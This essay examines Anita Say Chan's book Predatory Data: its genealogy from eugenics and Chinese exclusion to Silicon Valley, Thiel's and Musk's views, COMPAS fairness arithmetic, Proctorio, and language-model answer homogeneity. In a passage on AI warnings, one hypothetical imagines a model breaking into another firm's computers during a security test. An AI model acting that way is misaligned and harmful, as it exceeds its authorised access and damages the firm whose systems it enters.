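# Anita Say Chan's critique of tech-elite futurism, longtermism and AI utopianism

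## Predatory Data and its history of eugenics

Anita Say Chan is a scholar of information and media at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In *Predatory Data* (2025), she argues that the ways technology companies collect data about people and predict their behavior descend from the eugenics movement. Eugenics, which the English statistician Francis Galton named in 1883, sought to improve human populations by controlling who reproduced and, in the United States, who could immigrate. The University of California Press published the book in January 2025, and it is free to read online.

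Chan earned her doctorate at MIT in the history and anthropology of science and technology. Her first book, *Networking Peripheries*, was about technology movements in Peruvian craft communities. At Illinois she founded the Community Data Clinic. *Chan Authors New Book Linking Eugenics, Big Tech*, from the university's supercomputing centre, NCSA, quotes her definition of predatory data as the "habitual use of data and research methods that exploits the ...". She says its purpose is power or profit for someone else.

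After an introduction, three chapters cover eugenics and its legacy. The first is about immigration, "race suicide" and what Chan calls the eugenic information market. The second is about streamlining and the "future city", and the third is about cognitive elites, people who supposedly owe their position to high measured intelligence. The later chapters discuss feminist, immigrant and community researchers who worked with data in other ways, including those at Hull House, a settlement house in Chicago. According to New Books Network's *Anita Say Chan, "Predatory Data"*, these alternatives take up half the book.

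Four more terms come from the ideas about the future that Chan and critics close to her oppose. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and effort do the most good. Longtermism, which many effective altruists hold, is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. These definitions don't mention breeding or racial rank, so anyone who calls the ideas eugenic has to show a connection.

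Chan uses genealogy, which traces a present practice's descent from earlier ones in order to question its authority. Descent can mean that an institution survives, with the same office or body of law still sorting people. It can also mean that only a technique survives, used by people who may never have heard of its inventors. In other cases, two practices merely resemble each other. Resemblance can be a good reason to worry about a practice, but it is not evidence of where the practice came from.

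### The Downieville album

John T. Mason was constable and later justice of the peace in Downieville, an old gold-rush town north-east of Sacramento, California. He kept a small album of identification photographs of Chinese people living in Sierra County. Stanford University Libraries' catalogue entry, *Photograph Album of Chinese Men and Women in Sierra County, 1890-1930*, lists 176 photographs, most of them from 1894. The album gives names, ages, heights, occupations, places of residence and physical marks, such as a crooked finger or a mole under the ear. Mason kept adding notes for years. The album records that twenty-one of the people died and eleven returned to China. Mason's note on a sixty-two-year-old man who left in 1906 reads "told never to come back".

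The photographer was Decatur Dudley Beatty, Mason's son-in-law. Beatty ran a photographic studio in Grass Valley, although the California Historical Society's *National Library Week* (2017) post describes him as a federal immigration inspector. He came to Downieville because a new federal requirement had created demand for photographs. The Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882 barred Chinese labourers from entering the country. It also required officials to record each labourer's name, age, occupation, last residence and, in wording that PBS SoCal quotes, "physical marks of peculiarities". The Geary Act of 1892 extended the ban by ten years and required Chinese residents to obtain certificates proving their right to stay or face arrest. Congress then added a photograph to the certificate. Thomas Geary, the California congressman behind the act, told the House that a written description of one Chinese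 man would fit any other.

Officials in Downieville therefore produced two sets of records in 1894. A deputy federal tax collector registered the residents and issued the certificates that determined who could remain in the United States. No law required Mason, a local constable, to keep his album, and it didn't settle anyone's right to stay. He probably used it to keep track of who was in his district and who had left. The historian Erika Lee thinks it may be an early case of local police monitoring immigrants on their own initiative.

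*Predatory Data* (2024), Publishers Weekly's prepublication review of the book, credited Chan with the much larger claim that Downieville's Chinese residents were the first population monitored through data collection, and that they were monitored because "eugenicists in charge of public policy" believed the community had hereditary vices. They cannot have been the first, and the claim conflicts with Chan's own chronology. In a commentary for Political Research Associates' *The Public Eye* (2025), she dates photographic identification of Chinese immigrants to the Page Act of 1875, fifteen years before the first date in Mason's album. By 1875 the federal census had been counting the population for most of a century. The part about eugenicists is doubtful too. Mason was a small-town policeman, and Geary's stated reason for demanding photographs was that officials could not tell Chinese people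 apart, which is a racist argument but not one about heredity.

The Page Act of 1875 is the better starting point for Chan's history. It applied at first to Chinese women, who had to submit photographs and written documents to American officials to prove that they were not prostitutes. Chan writes that in practice officials consistently refused them entry. She calls the arguments behind the act eugenic. The word did not yet exist in 1875, and the United States would have no organised eugenics movement for another generation, but the ideas were already circulating. Galton had published his first essay on inherited talent in 1865, and respected American doctors were describing Chinese women as a danger to white boys. Brookings names three of these doctors, including the founder of the medical college that passed to the University of California.

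Eugenicists did not always claim Chinese exclusion as their own. Harry Laughlin, who advised Congress on immigration in the 1920s, was probably the most influential eugenicist in American politics. His *Europe as an emigrant-exporting continent* gave the House committee a short history of immigration law, which appears to class the 1882 Chinese Exclusion Act as economic legislation, along with an 1885 law protecting American workers from contract labour. That is awkward for an account in which eugenics comes first and surveillance follows. It looks more as if officials built the surveillance to enforce a racial labour policy, and eugenicists later found it useful.

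Exclusion does support a claim about continuity in identification techniques. Moy, in *Measured as Criminals and Labeled as Tea*, describes the large federal apparatus that enforced it with photographs, interrogations and Bertillon measurement, a French police method of identifying offenders by their body measurements. Border agencies still photograph and measure people to establish their identity. The Downieville album is a related technique, but its link to eugenics is one of resemblance, in that Mason, like the eugenicists, thought a whole population suspect and recorded its physical traits.

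### "Race suicide" and immigration restriction

The connection to eugenics becomes much firmer after 1900. "Race suicide" was the fear that native-born white Americans were having too few children while immigrants of supposedly inferior stock had many. The anthropologist Sophie Bjork-James recounts in the same issue of the Political Research Associates quarterly that the sociologist and eugenicist Edward A. Ross coined the phrase. President Theodore Roosevelt took up the theme in a 1905 speech on motherhood. Ross had immigration from Asia in mind, but others soon applied the idea to southern and eastern Europeans. Prescott Hall, a Boston lawyer who co-founded the Immigration Restriction League, made an openly eugenic case for restricting immigration in a 1919 article that Global Boston reproduces.

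People made money from eugenics, which is what Chan means by an information market. Madison Grant's *The Passing of the Great Race* (1916), which warned that immigrants would exterminate America's superior classes, went through eight editions. Psychologists sold intelligence tests to schools and the army. One of them, Henry Goddard, had examined arrivals at Ellis Island and, Chan reports, concluded that more than 80 per cent of non-Nordic immigrants were "feebleminded".

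She then writes that these data helped bring race-based quotas into the immigration acts of 1917 and 1924. However, the 1917 act imposed a literacy test and barred most of Asia, while numerical quotas arrived in 1921 and became stricter in 1924. The 1924 act initially set each nationality's quota at two per cent of its foreign-born residents in the 1890 census, which Congress chose because most Italians, Poles and Russian Jews had not yet come. So a census taken for other reasons determined how many people could enter, and eugenicists supplied the argument for using it that way.

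Even so, this is Chan's best example of an institution that survived. The Bureau of Immigration took over enforcing Chinese exclusion around 1900 and went on to administer the quotas. Its work passed to the Immigration and Naturalization Service and then, in 2003, to the Department of Homeland Security. Lee (2002) had already argued in *The Chinese Exclusion Example* that exclusion mattered less as a single law than as a precedent for admitting, deporting, documenting and watching immigrants of every origin. Congress abolished the national-origins quotas in 1965, but the files, the inspectors and the power to deport remained.

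### From the universities to the smart city

Chan attributes the respectability of eugenics in large part to universities. According to Publishers Weekly, she traces its growth into an authoritative field at Harvard, Northwestern and Berkeley. GZERO Media's opinion piece *One day we will look stupid, or cruel, or both* (2024) reports that the presidents of Columbia, Princeton and MIT also supported it. In her commentary, Chan writes that hundreds of American universities were teaching eugenics "by the turn of the century", but that date is a couple of decades too early, since the boom in courses and books came in the 1910s and 1920s.

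Eugenics researchers recorded family histories, test scores and bodily measurements, often of people in asylums and prisons. State legislatures and institutions used their conclusions to decide who could have children. Between 1907 and 1917, by Chan's count, fifteen states passed laws allowing doctors to sterilise convicted criminals or mentally ill and disabled people in state custody. Under California's law, doctors sterilised about twenty thousand people between 1909 and 1979, largely working-class Latina, Indigenous and Black women.

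Harvard and Berkeley now train data scientists, but that alone is weak evidence of continuity with eugenics, because a university can drop a field. The statistical methods are stronger evidence. Galton developed regression and correlation while studying heredity, and his follower Karl Pearson, also a committed eugenicist, turned them into a general statistical method. Much of modern prediction grew from that work. But drug trials and weather forecasts use the same mathematics, so its origins do not show which uses are predatory. Judging that requires looking at who is measured and what happens to them afterwards.

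The most speculative step in the book's history is the one to the smart city, where managers use sensors and data on residents to run traffic, energy or policing. Chan's second chapter is about streamlining, the style of smooth, tapered forms that American designers gave to trains and household goods between the wars. Enthusiasm for eugenics was widespread in popular culture in the same years, and Design Museum Den Bosch treats the fashion for streamlined design as one sign of it. The industrial designer Raymond Loewy, forecasting the clothes of the future, thought that "eugenic selection" might produce people handsome enough to wear very little. According to Publishers Weekly's summary, Chan argues that eugenics was a project of designing purified lives for elites by removing "anomalies", and that the smart city continues the same ideal.

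Loewy's remark shows that a leading designer was sympathetic to eugenics, but he kept no files on people and did not decide where they could live. Smart-city operators do collect data on residents and can use it to direct police or services, but their sensors and software came from elsewhere. Without a firm, planning office or method passed down from the streamline designers, the link is only a resemblance. That resemblance may be significant if a city's managers treat poor or foreign residents as faults in the system, but someone would have to show this for each city.

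### How direct is the line?

The publisher advertises *Predatory Data* as the first book to draw a "direct line" from the data and prediction techniques of past eugenicists to today's big data. Data & Society's *Resisting Predatory Data* (2025), which announces a talk by Chan, uses the same phrase. The press's open-access page for the book promises only to illuminate "connections", which is the better word because commercial and government data collection also has other origins, some of them more clearly linked to it.

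The United States has taken a census since 1790, originally to share out seats in Congress. Herman Hollerith built punched-card machines for the 1890 count, and his company became part of the firm now called IBM. In 1841 Lewis Tappan opened a credit-reporting agency in New York that gathered local informants' opinions of merchants and sold them to lenders. The agency survives as Dun & Bradstreet, and customer scoring today derives more from Tappan than from Mason. Life insurers were setting premiums by statistical category in the eighteenth century. Credit agencies and insurers were therefore classifying strangers to predict their behaviour or their deaths before Galton named eugenics.

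Chan could reply that these histories were never separate. American insurers charged Black customers more in the nineteenth century, and the quota law used the census for racial selection. This is a fair point, and it makes eugenics an important part of the history of using data to rank people, but it does not make eugenics the origin of the rest of that history.

### Chan's application to Homeland Security

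Chan warns in the book's conclusion that cries of existential crisis and xenophobic paranoia are "age-old strategies used to justify authoritarian practices" (*An Excerpt from Predatory Data*). Her autumn 2025 commentary applies this history to the Trump administration's tracking of immigrants. In February 2025 the Department of Homeland Security began a $200 million advertising campaign urging people without legal status to leave. The department's secretary, Kristi Noem, promised to hunt down those who stayed, but said that people who registered through an app called CBP Home and left at once might be allowed to return legally.

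Chan compares the app with the Page Act because both made immigrants document themselves to show they were the "good" kind. The comparison is slightly off, since the Page Act screened women who wanted to enter, whereas the app records people leaving. The Geary Act, which required residents to register or face arrest, is a closer match, as are Mason's notes on who had gone back to China.

She also describes a $30 million contract under which Palantir, a data-analysis company co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel, is to build a platform called ImmigrationOS for the deportation agency, ICE. It would combine tax filings, social security numbers and immigration records that separate agencies used to hold, and produce real-time profiles for choosing whom to detain and deport. ICE is the direct successor of the institution that ran exclusion, and it is making the same decision. The technique has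 changed a good deal, since Mason had to know whose face he was looking for, while an officer can use a combined database to find people he has never heard of.

The commentary's most important claim is Chan's prediction that the present campaign "will not end with immigrants alone". She holds that governments try out monitoring on immigrants and then extend it. Her historical example is sterilisation, which reached citizens after Chinese exclusion had accustomed the public to treating some groups as contaminants. The sequence is looser than she suggests, because the first sterilisation laws came before the European quotas, and state hospitals, not immigration officers, carried them out. Her present-day evidence is more direct. She cites arrests of legal residents, international students, citizens and protesters, and reports from May 2025 that the administration was discussing with Palantir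 a parallel database on American citizens.

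## How Chan connects eugenics to today's tech elites

Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel also comes into Chan's argument because of what he has said about education. In the third chapter of her book she turns to beliefs about intelligence. Chan (2025), in *Of Merit, Metrics, and Myth*, as the chapter is called, uses the term techno-eugenics for eugenic ranking of people carried on through digital technology and by its promoters. Dmitry Belyaev (2026), in *Цифровая евгеника под маской нейтральных данных*, a Russian review whose title means "digital eugenics under the mask of neutral data", goes through the book in detail. His account of this part comes down to four beliefs:

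1. Intelligence is a single quantity that people inherit and can do little to change.
2. Tests measure it, so they can rank people.
3. Schooling cannot raise a low score, so public money spent on educating low scorers is wasted.
4. The most intelligent people have a right to plan the future for everyone else.

Chan rejects all four beliefs. She thinks eugenicists held them a century ago and that some of the most powerful people in Silicon Valley now hold them or something close to them. The eugenicists published their views, but one mostly has to infer such beliefs from the billionaires' remarks about other subjects, such as tuition fees and birth rates.

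### From IQ tests to *The Bell Curve*

Chan's example of ranking people by test is Henry Goddard's work at Ellis Island in 1913. According to Belyaev, she objects that the questions made no sense to people newly arrived from abroad, and that officials deported many more immigrants afterwards. Katz (2022), in *Intelligence Under Racial Capitalism*, cites an American health official who also discussed using such tests to turn immigrants back, in 1914.

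Goddard tested fewer than two hundred arrivals, whom his assistants had picked out of the line, so his finding that some 80 per cent were "feebleminded" did not describe arrivals in general. When he published it in 1917, he thought a poor environment was a more likely explanation than heredity.

The case against public education depends on the belief that intelligence is fixed. Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who produced the first practical intelligence test in 1905, wanted to find schoolchildren who needed extra teaching. Eugenicists instead took low scores as proof of biological inferiority, which made state schools and welfare look useless and inequality look natural. Testing becomes eugenic when people believe the scores measure something inborn and permanent, and adopt policies that treat low scorers as a burden.

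Richard Herrnstein, a Harvard psychologist, and Charles Murray, a libertarian think-tank writer, revived that combination in *The Bell Curve* (1994). They also popularised the phrase "cognitive elite", which Chan uses in her chapter's subtitle. The roughly 800-page book sold more than 400,000 copies, according to the New Statesman. Herrnstein and Murray argued that intelligence is highly heritable and that differences between groups change little over time. Murray already wanted to end public assistance to the poor, and the claims about genes gave him another argument for it.

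A trait is heritable to the extent that genetic differences account for the differences between people in a given population. A heritable trait can still change with the environment. Height is highly heritable, yet average heights rose in many countries during the twentieth century as people ate better. Someone could therefore accept a high estimate for the heritability of intelligence and still think that better schools would help.

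People can also believe in a cognitive elite without being eugenicists. In *The Smart Set*, in the Claremont Review of Books, Murray places *The Bell Curve* in a long line of books about an economy that increasingly favours the smart. The first is Michael Young's *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), a satire on rule by the clever, and a later one is a 1991 book by Robert Reich, who became Bill Clinton's labour secretary. Neither man wanted to control who had children. Herrnstein and Murray went further by giving genes a large part in the outcome, but even they worried about a cognitive elite cut off from everyone else. They are better evidence for the first three beliefs on the list than for the fourth.

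The historian Quinn Slobodian has a different explanation for the revival. Writing in The Guardian in 2025, he connects the surge of talk about IQ in the 1990s to the information economy, which had made knowledge workers look like the source of future prosperity. At the same time, programmes for gifted children were selecting bright pupils from public schools. One of them was Curtis Yarvin, a software engineer who now argues for a kind of technological monarchy. If Slobodian is right, the industry's interest in IQ can be explained without eugenics, because companies that pay very well for one kind of intelligence have an obvious reason to think highly of it.

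Still, Thiel can be linked to a set of ideas from the 1990s. Durán's *The Sovereign Individual* (2025) describes a 1997 book of the same name as the "radical bible" of tech's cognitive elite. In that book, James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg predicted that digital technology would let the most able people escape the control of nation states. Thiel wrote a preface for the 2020 edition. This is much better evidence that ideas were passed on than a general resemblance, although these ideas are about money and the state, with little about breeding.

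### Thiel on college

Chan cites Thiel's repeated doubts about the value of mass higher education. According to Publishers Weekly, she also compares the rhetoric of Thiel and Elon Musk with the old complaint that public education is a waste.

Thiel acted on his doubts in 2011, when he chose the first group of young people he would pay $100,000 each to leave college and start companies. According to GOOD's *Will PayPal Billionaire Peter Thiel's Team of College Dropouts Change Learning*, he believes that talented, entrepreneurial students don't need degrees. The payment had reached $200,000 by August 2025. Arshad (2025), in *These Gen Z and millennial founders dropped out of college*, puts the combined value of companies built by former fellows at more than $100 billion.

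His stated reason, as he told Newsweek (2017), was that college had seen "an incredible escalation in price without corresponding improvements in the product", and he compared student debt to the technology and housing bubbles. This argument does not depend on any view about heredity.

Another problem with the comparison to eugenics is that the two complaints are about different people. Eugenicists thought schooling was wasted on those with low scores, whereas Thiel pays people to leave college because he thinks they are exceptionally able. Both assume that ability exists before teaching starts, but plenty of economists assume much the same when they argue that a degree mainly certifies ability the student already had. Chan's case would be stronger if she could show Thiel arguing that ordinary pupils cannot benefit from school, but his remarks about tuition fees are not evidence of that.

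### Musk on intelligence and birth rates

Musk's statements are closer to the older movement. In a 2015 biography he said that "if each successive generation of smart people has fewer kids, that's probably bad". The remark assumes that smart people's children tend to be smart, and expresses a preference about who should reproduce. The Friday Times' *AI, Silicon Valley Ideologies And The Meaning Of Humanity* reports that Shivon Zilis, an executive at his company Neuralink who has children with him, says he "really wants smart people to have kids".

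Galton wanted the gifted to have larger families too, which people later called positive eugenics to distinguish it from sterilisation and other ways of preventing births. But wishing for larger families is different from using the state to bring them about. Marx (2023), in *Why Silicon Valley is bringing eugenics back*, points out that Musk stops short of wanting other people to have fewer children, since he wants the whole population to grow. Marx also objects that Musk talks as if the decline had already begun, when the world's population had reached eight billion and was still rising, though more slowly than before.

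Chan's strongest evidence about Musk concerns race. According to Belyaev, she writes in the book's conclusion that Musk publicly supported "replacement" theories, which hold that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants, and that he spread memes about "white genocide" in 2023. These ideas closely resemble the fear of "race suicide" that eugenicists used to argue for immigration quotas. The resemblance is alarming even if Musk has never read them, because the supposed threat is the same and so is the policy it is used to support.

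*Mother Jones* covered this part of the book's argument in the month the book came out. The opening of its article, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, says that Musk and Thiel have "overtly promoted fraudulent race science". All the examples in the opening are Musk's. In January 2024, a user of X, Musk's social network, suggested that students at historically Black institutions had lower IQs. Musk replied that it would take "an airplane crashing and killing hundreds of people" to end diversity policies. His reply assumes that hiring those graduates would be dangerous, though it doesn't mention IQ.

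The article also says that Musk's wish to end remote work in government is less surprising if one sees him as a techno-eugenicist, because remote work helps disabled people. This inference is weak, since many managers dislike remote work, usually for reasons unrelated to disability. Both statements are the journalist's, not Chan's.

Neither Musk nor Thiel says in any of these remarks that high intelligence gives him a right to plan everyone's future. Belyaev attributes that claim to the tech elite as a whole when he summarises Chan, and his main example is a manifesto she quotes near the end of the book. In it, an unnamed Silicon Valley ideologue, probably the investor Marc Andreessen, declares that technology is the engine of progress and that regulating it will end in catastrophe. Belyaev compares this to the social Darwinist idea that the strong should dominate unhindered for the common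 good. But the manifesto's demand that governments leave developers alone is not a plan for everyone's future. Chan can fairly reply that if nobody regulates the developers, they will make the decisions anyway, but that argument is about their power and doesn't depend on their intelligence.

### "Existential crisis" and hype

When Chan calls cries of "existential crisis" an old authoritarian tactic, she seems to mean demographic fears, though readers who follow debates about AI could easily think she means the risk of human extinction from AI. She pairs the phrase with xenophobia and says that such cries serve to "resecure majority populations' dominance". That is a plausible purpose for warnings about immigrants or white birth rates, but it would be an odd one for a warning that AI might kill everybody. The passage does not mention extinction, and Chan attributes "white genocide" memes to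 Musk in the same concluding chapter.

Chan also describes a second fear, about technology. She writes that a new generation of "techno-eugenic promoters" offers "darkly cast depictions of present technological decline" alongside the industry's usual hype. By decline she seems to mean stagnation. Thiel has complained for years that innovation outside computing has slowed, and he wants more technology, built faster, whereas people who fear extinction from AI tend to worry that it is advancing too quickly.

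Chan is right that these anxieties are old. *Elites Against Extinction*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, traces Musk's outlook to British aristocrats who worried about the decline of civilisation well over a century ago. It also discusses J. B. S. Haldane, an early twentieth-century geneticist who wrote about human extinction and thought growing embryos outside the womb could serve eugenic ends.

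Chan thinks that hype about AI and gloom about social decline both keep the same people in charge. Optimists promise that AI will bring a better future if its developers have money and freedom, while pessimists say that society will decay unless those developers rescue it. In her view, both positions depend on spreading what she calls a "probable world", the future that prediction systems present as most likely, and on giving more power to classes that already dominate.

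Chan's theory explains a good deal about how technology companies talk to investors and governments, but it is hard to test. If an executive's optimism and pessimism both serve the elite, almost nothing he says could count against the theory. Looking at what speakers ask for would be a better test. Someone who warns of decline and wants fewer immigrants and no regulation fits Chan's description, but it applies much less well to someone who warns about AI and wants outside inspectors with the power to stop his own company.

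None of this amounts to a critique of longtermism. In the passage on existential crisis, Chan does not name longtermism, effective altruism, transhumanism or artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Neither the publisher's abstract nor Belyaev's eight pages on the book mention them by name. Chan discussed the book with Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in April 2025. From that discussion, Data & Society chose to quote Gebru and Torres on superintelligence and existential threats, and Chan on building solidarity.

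Two points in Belyaev's review come close to these ideas. First, he defines techno-eugenics as an obsession with "improving" human potential through technology, which sounds like transhumanism. This definition is looser than one based on ranking people, since it is possible to want longer and healthier lives for everyone without ranking anyone. Second, he reports Chan's criticism of charities that adopt venture capital methods and collect detailed data to separate deserving recipients from the rest. Effective altruists also like data, but they generally use it to compare what different programmes achieve for the money, and a programme that gives malaria nets to a whole district does not select recipients by who deserves them.

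### Scholarly reviews

Scholars who have reviewed the book mostly like it. *Choice*, which reviews books for academic libraries, endorses its comparison between eugenicists, who called their practices "evidence-based", and companies whose algorithms harm minorities "under the guise of technological impartiality". Belyaev, who teaches philosophy at Lipetsk State Pedagogical University, praises its range and says nobody had worked out the connection between scientific racism and big data in such detail before. He complains mildly that it jumps between periods, so the link between Victorian England and Silicon Valley isn't always clear. He would also have liked more on undemocratic governments.

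His most interesting criticism, which he raises and then withdraws, is that a conservative critic could accuse Chan of stretching the word "eugenics", because she applies "techno-eugenics" to everything from biometric surveillance to billionaires' antisocial remarks. He answers that all her examples share a wish to strengthen the "best" people at the expense of the "superfluous", which he considers the core of eugenics. That definition is too broad. Aristocrats and slaveholders favoured some people at the expense of others long before Galton, and so does any employer who gives all the bonuses to the top performers. Without heredity or reproduction in the definition, "eugenics" becomes a strong word for inequality. It describes Musk's remark about smart people's children quite well but is a poor fit for Thiel's complaint about tuition fees.

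### Whether the ancestry of a belief matters

Even if Chan had shown that every one of these beliefs came from eugenicists, it would not follow that the beliefs are false. Philosophers call that inference the genetic fallacy. The Friday Times comes close to committing it when it suggests that some of Musk's ideas may go back to his grandfather. The grandfather, who died when Musk was two, was a leader of the Technocracy movement, which in the 1930s wanted scientists and engineers to rule instead of elected politicians.

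The best defence of Chan's method is that genealogy can be useful without refuting anything. It can expose a premise that people no longer notice, so that they can check it. Anyone who says that smart people should have more children, for instance, has to assume that intelligence passes down in families and that the world is short of it. Galton's contemporaries were already arguing about both assumptions.

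Genealogy can also reveal a motive for holding a belief. A billionaire who believes he owes his fortune to superior intelligence would probably enjoy believing it whether or not it was true. We therefore need better evidence than his confidence, but his motive doesn't show that he is wrong.

The same test applies to warnings about AI, even though they are not what Chan meant by existential crisis. Many of the best-known warnings come from people who run AI companies and gain if the public thinks their products are immensely powerful. Suspicion would be reasonable if their word were the only evidence, but less so if outsiders could check what the companies reported.

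If an AI company announced that one of its models had broken into another firm's computers during a security test, the company would have interests at stake, since it sells the model and might also want a reputation for candour. But the other firm could check its own records, and if they confirmed the break-in, nobody would need to trust the company's motives to believe it. The company's explanation of why the model did it would require more trust, because the company would be judging its own product. Even a confirmed break-in would be a long way from extinction, so anyone arguing for that larger danger needs further evidence, whatever they stand to gain.

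## Prediction, AI futures and Chan's alternative

Chan responds to the "probable world" by defending what she calls improbable worlds, meaning ways of life and outcomes that are statistically or politically in the minority and persist against the odds. Her examples range from Earth, in a universe mostly hostile to life, to minority communities that thrive under pressure to assimilate. In the published excerpt on the subject, Chan argues that predictive AI makes such worlds harder to notice. Maps, shopping sites, social media and language models work out the most probable answer from a body of data, so they favour whatever is most common in the data. She accepts that this answer is sometimes the safest choice, but objects that in other cases it is wrong or repeats the majority's prejudices. She also argues that people surrounded by such answers come to see one future as the only one.

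Chan, Hassan and Pyo, in *Decolonizing Data Infrastructures*, call this "AI mono-futurism" and object that the only future offered is European and American. *Predicted*, written for UC Press, makes a similar argument and argues that the biggest risk of AI is that people will silently accept their future as already settled.

### A small example

Suppose 90 per cent of a set of records are labelled A and 10 per cent are labelled B. A system built to give the most likely answer will always predict A. If new cases follow the same pattern, it will be right 90 per cent of the time but wrong about every B. A system that samples in proportion to the records will still predict B a tenth of the time, but its random guesses will match new cases only 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An engineer judged on average accuracy therefore has a reason to choose the first system.

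The effect grows if the answers feed back into the records. If each year's records were half the previous year's records and half the first system's answers, B's share would fall from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5. Chan's example of music platforms fits this pattern. She reports artists' complaints that recommendation systems push them to compose for tastes the platforms have already measured, which leaves less unusual music for the systems to recommend next.

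Chan is right about systems that always choose the most likely answer, but her broader claim that prediction presents a single future doesn't follow. A forecast of 90 per cent A and 10 per cent B describes two futures, and B is ignored only when someone decides to act on the larger number alone. She also uses "improbable" for both the statistically rare and the politically powerless, though a group can be one without being the other. Under apartheid, Black South Africans had almost no political power but were a large majority, so a system that favoured the most common records would have favoured theirs.

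### COMPAS

Judges in several American states have used COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Chan cites it as a system that overpredicted crime by Black people and underpredicted crime by white people. Her source is ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation that compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the following two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk.

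Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, rejected the charge of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a high-risk label should be equally likely to be correct whatever the defendant's race, a standard called predictive parity. Calibration applies the same standard to every score. ProPublica's own figures come close to predictive parity. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) report that, among defendants predicted to reoffend, the prediction was correct for 59 per cent of white defendants and 63 per cent of Black defendants.

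Both sides had calculated correctly. In 2016 Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a tool generally cannot satisfy both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, with 500 reoffenders in the first and 200 in the second. In each group, the tool flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend. It therefore flags 300 people rightly and 200 wrongly in the first group, and 120 rightly and 80 wrongly in the second. The first group has 500 people who don't reoffend, so its false positive rate is 40 per cent. The second has 800, so its rate is 10 per cent.

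In general, let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *c* the share of reoffenders the tool catches, and *v* the share of flagged people who do reoffend. Then:

false positive rate = *c* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If *c* and *v* are the same for both groups, the group with the higher *p* must have the higher false positive rate, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

None of this is a bias towards the most common record. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a processing error that raised the two-year reoffending rate in the data from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. At either rate, most defendants did not reoffend, so a system that always predicted the most likely outcome would have rated everyone safe. Black defendants also outnumbered white defendants in the Broward data.

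The fault is more likely in the records, which count arrests. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, a well-calibrated score will reproduce that difference in court. Chan's complaint that prediction reproduces "discriminatory hierarchies" covers this, but making more room for rare answers would not fix it. A court would need to get better records or stop using the score to decide whom to lock up.

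### Proctorio

Proctorio, which monitors students through their webcams during exams, suits Chan's argument better. She writes that at the University of Illinois it too often flagged students of colour and students with visual impairments for cheating. The Urbana-Champaign campus adopted it when the pandemic moved exams online. Students complained for months about privacy, discrimination and accessibility, and more than a thousand people signed a petition. In January 2021 the university announced it would drop the software after the summer term.

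Nobody seems to have published a count of flags by group for Illinois, which would be stronger evidence than complaints. But in the same year, Lucy Satheesan, a student researcher, tested the face-detection software that Proctorio appeared to be using and found that it missed more than half of the Black faces. A common cause of this failure is training a detector on too few dark-skinned faces, which biases it towards the majority in the statistical sense.

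Students with visual impairments face a slightly different problem. Proctorio treats leaning close to the screen or unusual eye movements as signs of cheating because they depart from what it counts as normal. This is a clear case of a system making improbable behavior suspect, although Proctorio doesn't predict anyone's future.

### Sameness and originality in language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually picks among them partly at random, so it can say B now and then, like the second system in the example. In practice, models often give the common answer even more frequently than that system would.

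Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and used them to study how much models' answers vary. In one test, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, with random sampling switched on. The answers fell mainly into two clusters, a large one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. The models came from rival developers, so a user could not have avoided the river metaphor by switching between them. Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, gave 20 models prompts that have many good answers and found that the models' answers varied less than human writers' did. Larger models often produced less variety than smaller ones from the same family.

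Part of the cause is the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Developers reward the model for answers that people prefer, and Jiayi Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that people tend to prefer familiar text. They also found a simple partial remedy, which is to ask the model for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. This made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

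Other results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can only repeat what is common. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard assumptions about how fast a computer can solve certain problems. One of these problems, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that the running time must grow roughly as the square of the list's length, but the new exponent is 1.9992. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams says that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman simplified and strengthened. Because the assumption was standard, most of the material about 3SUM in the model's training data probably treated it as true.

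In the 90/10 example, suppose 100 of 1,000 records come from one district, and 80 of those 100 have the answer B. The most likely answer overall is A, but for someone from that district it is B. A prompt can likewise supply context that makes a generally rare answer the most likely one.

Rewards can go further because they change the model itself. If a checker can confirm that B is correct, training can reward the model whenever it produces B, raising B's probability from 10 per cent towards 100. The model then gives a single answer again, but now it is B instead of the majority's answer.

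This works for proofs because a proof is either right or wrong. A metaphor, a style of music or a way of life can't be checked this way, and those are mostly what Chan wants to protect. Her worry about them is well supported, even though the general claim about AI is too strong.

### Hull House

Chan's alternative is data pluralism, which means keeping many local methods, formats and purposes of data work instead of one universal system. She expects it to be slow because it depends on patient relationships between people who differ. Her main historical model is Hull House, which Jane Addams and Ellen Gates Starr founded in Chicago in 1889. According to Data & Society, in her April 2025 talk she called Hull House a "pluralistic space for data solidarity" where immigrants and feminist researchers shut out of universities pushed back against social Darwinism.

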